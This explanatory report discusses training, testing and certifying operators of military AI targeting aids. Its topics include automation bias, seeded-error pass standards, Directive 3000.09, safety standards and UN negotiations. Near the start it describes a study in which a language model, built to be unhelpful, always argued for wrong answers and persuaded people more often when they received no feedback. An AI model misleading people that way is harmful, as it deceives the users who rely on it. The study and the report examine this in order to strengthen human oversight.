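Trainees also need to find out the right answer after they judge an output. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model. In some conditions the model was helpful and always argued for the right answer, and in others it was unhelpful and always argued for the wrong one. When people learned the answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. A year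 of operational experience may teach an operator little about a targeting model if she never finds out which targets were real.

Feedback that arrives only at the end can lead people to correct the wrong thing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied 26 people in a naval game funded by the US Office of Naval Research. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players made a decision once a minute for up to seven minutes and saw the final score at the end.

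Players who sent defenders late and a few at a time tended to score higher, but the defence adviser favoured sending them at once. After a bad result, many players left their defence as it was and delayed their attack, which mattered less, apparently because they blamed the wrong adviser. This finding is tentative because Parakh and Feigh inferred the blame from players' moves, without analysing what players said about the advisers, and because their standard for good play was simply the strategy that had scored best.

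Several tools may contribute to one targeting recommendation. If an instructor tells the crew only that a strike was wrong, they may stop trusting the vision model even though the fault was an old database entry. In the debriefing, the instructor should go back through the steps and show which output was wrong and what evidence could have exposed the error.

### A syllabus and a pass standard

These results suggest a sequence for a course. The details below are a proposal:

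| Stage | What trainees do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | Identify vehicles without the model | They cannot check a label if they cannot recognise a launcher |
| Failure lessons | Compare right and wrong outputs, and put the difference into a rule | Use alone often doesn't reveal the boundaries |
| Guided practice | Handle false labels, missing marks and old images, with the answer after each case | Practice with one kind of error may not protect against another |
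| Full workload | Do the same with a queue and radio traffic, then go through the mistakes | Checking has to survive time pressure |

Instructors can choose errors from seeded-error tests, starting with those that operators missed most often. Classifying the errors helps instructors avoid teaching the same kind repeatedly. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) discusses a scheme that sorts automation errors by their visible symptoms to help design training scenarios, and proposes another to complement it.

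The final assessment could have three parts. One is a knowledge test on what the system does with an object outside its list, what a score means on a given road and when to switch the system off. An operator who wrongly believes that the model can output "unknown" should fail, however well she does on the other questions.

In a prediction task, trainees see new scenes and predict what the system will mark and whether it will be right. About half of the scenes should come from conditions in which the system often fails. Otherwise, if the system is right 90% of the time, a trainee could score 90% by always predicting success.

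Training ends with a simulator session with a normal workload and unannounced errors. Assessors score how often operators catch wrong advice separately from how often they accept right advice, because a single total can hide a lack of judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the share of trials in which people relied on an AI appropriately rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest. The share rose because people accepted more of the AI's advice, which was right 75% of the time, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Across all the displays, people accepted about 72% of right advice and rejected about 39% of wrong advice.

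The number of errors matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose trainees must catch 80% of the wrong outputs in the session:

| Wrong outputs in the session | Needed to pass | Chance of passing for someone who catches 60% in the long run | Chance of passing for someone who catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 34% | 92% |
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 93% |
| 20 | 16 | 5% | 96% |

If a test includes only five wrong outputs, a third of weak operators would pass by luck. Far fewer would pass that way with twenty, but if one output in ten is wrong, a trainee has to judge 200 outputs, which takes more than three hours at one a minute. Assessors could spread the test over several sessions. They might also require trainees to accept 90% of correct outputs, so that nobody passes by rejecting everything.

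The 80% and 90% marks are only examples. A commander has to set them according to how bad each error is and how often the system errs in service. Suppose 95% of target alerts are right and a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed launcher. An operator who accepts 90% of right alerts must then reject 19% of wrong ones to do no more harm than accepting every alert would. The standard should be far above that minimum, since checking also takes time.

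Even a unit's best vehicle experts should train in the simulator. In the quiz experiment by Gor and colleagues, skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice, one weak team followed too much bad advice, and middling teams struck the best balance.

### Can training make up for a poor display?

Some researchers doubt that training can do much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that standard remedies, including training, can even make a problem bigger. For example, if a unit adds a lesson for every flaw in a display, operators must remember a long list of exceptions during a busy shift.

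The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors, shows the risk of blaming a crew too quickly. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), the Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. In its own review, the Navy criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators proficient with older equipment. Better training on the new equipment might also have helped.

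Other evidence suggests that training can reduce automation bias. In the Berlin experiment, encountering one wrong diagnosis cut commission errors from 20% to 5%. This is compatible with the review if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a reduction of three quarters would still be valuable in a targeting cell. The West Point cadets also followed wrong advice less often than civilians, though training may not be the reason. Puscas argues that interface design alone cannot make up for a lack of effective training.

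Training works mainly when operators can get the evidence they need from the display. When they can't, the display has to be improved. Training can teach an operator to zoom in on the vehicle and look for a hose, but it could not have helped the captain of the *Vincennes* read the airliner's altitude from large screens that did not show it. When experts can find an error but ordinary crews miss it, testers can compare trained and untrained crews on both the current display and an improved one. A better display also reaches every operator on every shift, while training must be repeated whenever the crew changes.

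### Skill decay and new versions of the model

Hawley describes how operators who mostly supervise automation get less practice at the work itself and can lose basic proficiency. Simulator sessions help, but it is hard to recreate the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in. In the Berlin experiment, the habit of checking lasted for a session of about two hours, but this doesn't show how much of it would remain after six months. A unit could find out by retesting some of its operators after one, three and six months, and schedule refresher training before *r* falls below the pass mark.

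A model update can make good training misleading. Puscas warns that people carry habits from an older interface to a new one, and says training must cover how a system changes and where it is weakest. If a system keeps learning in service, instructors cannot show trainees exactly how it will behave, because it may learn something different in the field.

When a unit receives a new version of a model, its instructors can run both versions on the same recorded images. Suppose the old model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and the new one corrects 60 of those errors but makes 20 new ones. The new model makes 60 errors instead of 100, but operators have not learned to expect 20 of them. The next lesson should use those 20 images, along with some of the corrected ones so that operators stop distrusting labels that are now reliable. Operators could then repeat the prediction task, and anyone who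 fails it could return to the simulator. Whether they may stay on duty in the meantime is a matter for formal qualification.

### Military practice and the 2023 declaration

Patriot operators who learn to query a track get some practice in judging a machine. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises do too, and they showed that they recognised the algorithms' limits when they switched off the ones that were failing.

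Many governments have promised to train their personnel by endorsing the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States developed this legally non-binding declaration, which was unveiled in The Hague in February 2023. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force Reserve unit, later put the number at 47 and noted that military AI includes decision-support systems as well as weapons.

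The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, includes a commitment by states to train people who use military AI and people who approve its use. The training should enable them to understand a system's capabilities and limitations well enough to make sound judgements in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration sets no test of that understanding, so a state could claim to have kept its promise by giving operators a lecture on the system's limits, even though a warning alone did little to help the students whom Bahner and colleagues tested.

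## Certifying the weapon, its interface and its operators

When an authority certifies something, it formally states that it meets a set standard. A lecture on a system's limits is not enough to certify operators, because nobody has checked what they learned. But even an operator who has passed a demanding test is only one part of what a unit depends on when it decides whether to strike the vehicle under the trees.

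### Five things to certify

An authority could certify each part of the system separately, or certify the parts working together. The results in the right-hand column are invented:

| What the authority certifies | What a pass means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It stays within stated error rates on a set of test images | It flags 95% of hostile vehicles and 5% of harmless ones |
| The weapon's safety | It does not fire by accident, and it stops on command | In 500 trials, the missile launched only after approval |
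| The interface | Trained operators can find and understand what they need | They found the image's age, the source of each report and the "reject" button |
| The operator | She has reached a set standard in a simulator | She accepted 90% of right alerts and rejected 80% of wrong ones |
| The combination | Trained people using this software version do a stated job well enough | Not yet tested |

Suppose the commander sets a lenient limit of one wrong target in every ten approved. The unit uses the system on the same country road as before, where 20 of 1,000 vehicles are hostile and the model flags 19 of them, plus 49 harmless ones. The operator approves 17 of the hostile vehicles and about 10 of the harmless ones, so 36% of her approvals are wrong. To stay within the limit, she would have to reject 96% of the false alerts.

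Every part passed its own test, and nobody performed below standard. On a road where one vehicle in ten is hostile, the same model and operator would just meet the limit, with about 86 right approvals and nine wrong ones. The certificates for the parts don't show this difference because none of them specifies what share of vehicles is hostile. Other mismatches can arise just as easily, for example if the operator qualified on an older version of the model, or if the interface passed at ten alerts an hour and the unit gets sixty.

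### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department requires realistic developmental and operational tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, no matter how it buys them. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.

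The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for instance by showing which actions they have to take and which the system will take. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements concern how operators run the system, so an interface could meet all of them while its operators still accepted water tankers as launchers.

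Another provision, closer to the tanker problem, calls for technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. In notes on the directive for CNAS, Scharre (2023) points out that this provision was new in the 2023 version and connects it with the opacity of deep learning, the method behind most vision models. But explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong outputs, so providing them does not show that operators will judge those outputs well.

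The military services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures to exercise appropriate judgement. They must also review the training periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand the system's limits under realistic conditions. The directive sets no pass mark, so a service could certify operators for attending a course without measuring how many of the system's wrong outputs they catch.

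Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

Before the weapon enters service, officials have to verify that its capabilities, interface, doctrine, procedures and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgement. This comes close to certifying the weapon, its interface and its operators together, but the directive does not define what counts as a demonstration. Some officials might accept a test in which a hand-picked crew smoothly handles ten correct alerts, while others might want typical operators and deliberately inserted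 errors.

Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects such as missiles and aircraft
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

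The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The exemption for defending bases probably covers batteries like Patriot, whose automated settings contributed to the shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption makes sense because such weapons have existed for decades and have to react in seconds. But people are bad at supervising automated weapons that act this quickly, so the exemption removes senior review from some of the hardest interfaces to design well. The rules on testing, interfaces and training still apply to exempt weapons.

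The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so much decision-support software falls outside it. It covers software that points out targets to the operator from inside a semi-autonomous weapon, but probably not software that does the same on a headquarters computer, even if an officer uses it to choose what the weapon will hit.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a weapon that chooses its own targets can meet the requirement for human judgement without a human in the loop. A person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. A user test of such a weapon therefore has to examine the decision to launch. Testers could give operators several areas, some full of vehicles that the weapon would mistake for targets, and count how often the operators launch into those areas.

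Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the same research service that, seven years after the Pentagon introduced the review, no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still largely unwilling to share information.

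### The directive in 2026

The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public standard. The White House also ordered a yearly review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Those methods could finally define what a demonstration of human judgement has to include, though the memorandum does not specifically require them to cover operators.

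Members of Congress have tried to influence the rewrite. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask how it was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that adversaries would manipulate these systems into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the review into law. The bill would require systems to let operators supervise and intervene, and to record the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of reports on failures and near misses. These records and reports would help an authority check whether operators perform in service as they did in the test.

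The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that these systems work under realistic conditions. But the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, following staff cuts in 2025. Liang considered the bill's passage uncertain.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a less detailed bill from the House of Representatives would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change". This may matter more to operators than the Senate's added detail, because software that draws up target lists would come under rules that now apply only to weapons.

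### Other routes to approval

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a review method or require user tests, but a reviewer has reason to ask for them. The law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and with the launcher detector this depends on what the operator does with a wrong label. Lawyers disagree about when software that only advises counts as a "means or method of warfare", so it is less clear whether a state must review it.

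Under the US standard MIL-STD-882E, system safety engineers rate each hazard by how severe and how probable it is, and they treat human error as one of the possible causes. For software, the standard also considers how much control the program has. If an accident could kill, a program that acts by itself gets the most rigorous checks, while one that only informs a person's decision gets fewer because the person provides a safeguard. The strength of that safeguard depends on the share of wrong outputs that operators reject. If one output in 100 is dangerously wrong and operators reject 60% of those, one output in 250 still gets through. Analysts who assumed that operators would catch nearly all of them would underestimate the risk.

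Under the same standard, engineers should remove a hazard through design if they can, and rely on procedures and training only after considering better options. A safety board that followed this order of preference would not accept a training slide about stale images if the developers could have shown the image's age beside the label.

The human readiness scale, published in 2021 as ANSI/HFES 400, is the most explicit about users. Its nine levels run from basic research on human performance to successful use in service, and it complements the better-known scale for technological maturity. At level 6, developers have demonstrated the design in a realistic simulation or the actual environment. Level 7 requires tests of the system's hardware and software with representative users in an operational environment. Level 8 requires tests of the completed system with such users in mission operations,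 and level 9 adds systematic monitoring in service. A launcher detector might have mature technology but a human readiness level of only 4 if developers have tested its display only in parts. However, the scale does not specify how many errors users must catch, so a test in which the model happened to make no errors could support a high level.

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, has the widest reach, covering AI throughout British defence, including software that is not part of a weapon. It makes senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and requires teams to assess risks, test systems throughout their life and consider how people and AI work together. It leaves the choice of user test to each team and the people who oversee it.

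The routes therefore demand quite different evidence about the people involved:

| Route | Evidence from users | How the water tanker could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | No set test, though reviewers can ask for results | Reviewers assume that the operator will notice the hose |
| MIL-STD-882E | Analysis of human error, with no set catch rate | Analysts count on a check that busy operators skip |
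| Human readiness scale | Tests with representative users, then monitoring | The tests contain hardly any wrong labels |
| JSP 936 | Testing and training that suit the risk | The team rates the risk too low |
| Directive 3000.09 | Demonstrated interface and training, certified operators | Officials accept a demonstration without errors |

A program could give lawyers, safety engineers and senior officials the same set of user test results. Testers would report *c* and *r* for typical crews, along with the workload and kinds of error they used.

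### The argument for certifying the combination

The case for a joint certificate has four premises:

1. Approval is meant to limit the harm a weapon does in use.
2. That harm depends on how the model, the display, the operators and the setting work together, and separate test results cannot predict it.
3. Tests with typical users can measure it.
4. The results hold only for software, people and uses similar to those in the test.

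If all four are true, the authority should certify a particular software version, operated by people with particular training, for a stated use. The certificate should lapse when one of these changes enough to matter.

Even officials who want faster purchases accept that a system's readiness depends partly on its users. In October 2026 the leaders of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that commanders must be able to use them in combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They intend to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to keep. But combat is a poor place to discover wrong labels, because the errors come to light only after they have caused harm.

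Strong evidence supports the claim that separate results cannot predict the joint result. In the road example, arithmetic could have exposed the problem if testers had known the share of hostile vehicles. In experiments, people's willingness to reject wrong advice also changed with the display, the workload and the timing, which no test of the model alone would have shown. The Department of Defense already accepts the point in part. Its manual for operational tests of AI, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires testers to evaluate the model together with the human-machine team.

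Measurement is the least reliable part of certifying the weapon, interface and operators together, because user tests have the limits already described and because an opponent will cause errors that no tester planted. A certificate for the combination is therefore less certain than it looks. Certifying only the parts leaves the same uncertainty but hides it in an assumption about what operators will do.

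The premise that results hold only for similar conditions makes certificates narrower and more expensive. Taken to an extreme, it would void a certificate whenever a developer changed a font. The authority has to say in advance which changes matter, and it can do so on the certificate itself. For the launcher detector, it might read:

| Item | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| Software | Version 4 of the model, with its threshold and display |
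| People | Operators who passed the simulator test within the last six months |
| Use | Daylight video from a slanting angle, where at least one vehicle in ten is hostile |
| Workload | Up to 30 alerts an hour for each operator |
| Not covered | Views from straight above, snow, or approval on the label alone |
| End date | Twelve months, or earlier if the model, display or training changes materially |

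A commander who reads this certificate learns that it does not cover the road with 20 hostile vehicles per 1,000. She could still use the detector there to decide where to send a second drone, but its detections alone would not justify a strike.

### Cost, urgency, turnover and updates

A user test with dozens of operators can cost more than a small piece of software. The authority can keep the expense in proportion by basing its demands on the worst plausible result of a wrong output:

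| Worst plausible result | Evidence from users before approval |
|---|---|
| A delay or a wasted flight | A few operators in a developmental test |
| Staff miss a threat or chase a false one | Typical operators with a normal workload and seeded errors |
| A strike on the wrong person or object | The same, plus unaided crews for comparison, long sessions with few errors and an assessor from outside the program |

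Developers have an interest in having their program placed in the top row. They may argue that it only ranks targets and that someone else decides, although the ranking determines which files are examined carefully. Someone independent of the developers should therefore assign the level.

Urgency is a harder objection, because people can die while a unit waits for permission to use a defence. In his memo of 28 September 2026 on weapons against drones, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, which makes it easier to approve than to refuse. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memo (Vincent,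 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The memo also sensibly lets officials give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where tests indicate low or manageable risk. If users catch all 30 seeded errors in a test, that might support such an approval, even though the true miss rate could still be almost 10%. The unit could use the system at one base for 60 days, with a second person checking each engagement where time allows, while testers collect more results. The approval should end automatically, because if it continues until somebody objects, it will become permanent without anyone having done the larger test.

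The memo also limits repeat safety reviews. An earlier review stands for the same "system, configuration and use case", as worded in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, and a service may reopen it only if an important change has made the weapon riskier. That is close to a certificate for the combination, but it leaves out the operators, so a second service could reuse the first one's review even if its crews had half the training. Adding the crews' qualifications to the list would fit the memo's own aims, because it says elsewhere that a purchase is not a success until people with the right training can use the system lawfully and safely.

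The combination test uses a sample of typical operators, and its result applies to others who have had the same training and passed the same individual test, so the weapon doesn't need a new test every time an operator leaves. If ten of a unit's 30 operators leave in a year, their replacements need about 33 hours in the simulator in total, at 200 outputs each and one output a minute. The authority should repeat the combination test on a sample if the training course gets shorter or the unit starts recruiting less experienced people.

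Frequent updates are the most serious practical problem, since a full user test could take longer than the gap between two versions. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires tests after a change to confirm that critical safety features still work, and monitoring to identify when further tests are necessary. An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it, and no figure defines how large that difference must be.

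Good records make smaller tests possible. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes September 2026 Pentagon rules that require teams to record the models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test software. The rules also require human approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. They cover code, but a similar record for a targeting model would let testers see what had changed and choose tests that fit the change.

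### An update that finds more launchers

Suppose a new version of the detector flags 98% of hostile vehicles instead of 95%, but also 8% of harmless ones instead of 5%. The unit watches a road within the certified use, where 100 of 1,000 vehicles are hostile. If the operators still accept 90% of right alerts and reject 80% of wrong ones, the results are:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
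| Right alerts | 95 | 98 |
| False alerts | 45 | 72 |
| Hostile vehicles approved | 85.5 | 88.2 |
| Harmless vehicles approved | 9 | 14.4 |
| Approvals that are wrong | 9.5% | 14% |

The update leads to about three more strikes on real launchers and five more on something else. A developer could truthfully announce that the new version misses fewer than half as many launchers, but it breaks the limit of one wrong approval in ten even if having 21% more alerts to check does not affect the operators' judgement. If the extra work lowered *r* from 80% to 70%, nearly 20% of approvals would be wrong.

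To stay within the limit, operators would have to reject about 86% of the false alerts. If the correlation within operators is 0.2 as before, testing 20 operators with six seeded errors each is equivalent to making about 60 independent observations. To demonstrate the required rate, they could miss only about six of the 120 errors, and a group that really catches 80% would miss about 24. The authority should therefore refuse the update at its present threshold and ask the developers to raise it. That would delay the program by a few days, much less than calling in 20 operators for a test they will almost certainly fail.

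Suppose the higher threshold brings detection to 97% and false alarms to 5.5%. Operators who perform as before would then approve 87.3 hostile vehicles and 9.9 harmless ones. The limit is again just out of reach, at 10.2%, so the unit would also need either slightly better checking or a somewhat narrower use. The developers add a link from each box to a second image, which should help operators reject more false alerts. Because the model's mistakes and the display have both changed, the authority has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts:

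| Part | What to do |
|---|---|
| Model | Run both versions on the same independent images and list the new mistakes |
| Weapon's safety | Check the software connection to the weapon, but don't repeat tests of the unchanged missile |
| Legal review | Send the reviewers the new error rates and user results |
| Interface | Test the new link, and test the whole display at the higher number of alerts |
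| Combination | Give a fresh sample of typical operators a seeded-error session built around the new mistakes |
| Operators | Teach everyone the new mistakes and have them predict where the new version will fail |

An operator who fails the prediction task should return to the simulator before approving strikes with the new version. She remains qualified on the old version and can stay on duty while the unit still uses it. The unit should keep the old version until it can staff a whole shift with people qualified on the new one. If both versions ran side by side, the same yellow box would be more reliable on one screen than on the next. If the old version turns out to have a dangerous fault, the unit can switch the detector off and search the video by eye until enough people qualify on the new one.

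If operators select every target and the weapon has no autonomous mode, it never needed senior review under the directive, so this update doesn't need a new one. For an autonomous weapon, officials could describe a rise in false alarms from 5% to 8% as a minor adjustment, even though it increased wrongful approvals by 60% in the example. The authority could avoid that argument by defining a material change in terms of the pair's results, for instance as any update that might raise wrongful approvals by 10%.

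### Drafts and disagreement at the United Nations

International rules would give states a common minimum for such certificates. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Working drafts from the UN expert group included measures to reduce automation bias among operators, along with testing, legal review and training. These measures reflect the fact that a person's presence is not enough, but the drafts do not specify how much a state must reduce the bias or how it would prove the reduction. A state could therefore respond with either a warning in the manual or a full seeded-error test.

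The group's final report sets out "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots urged governments to use these elements to negotiate, within a year, a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wanted binding rules drafted within a year. It has called for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, and its statement to the conference, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

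More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026 and agreed to spend two more years on proposals. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt legally binding rules quickly, while arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Decisions under the convention require every member's agreement, so a few states can block what most want. The compromise lets countries propose binding or non-binding rules.

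A binding rule would give campaigners and other states firmer grounds to object when a government certifies weapons without testing their operators, but it would still depend on evidence that governments usually keep secret. A non-binding text could arrive sooner and include the states that make the most advanced weapons, but a government could ignore it under pressure. Either text could leave out the software that marked the vehicle under the trees. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets by processing sensor data, and a program that proposes targets for a person to approve does not fit that description, even if the person approves every one.
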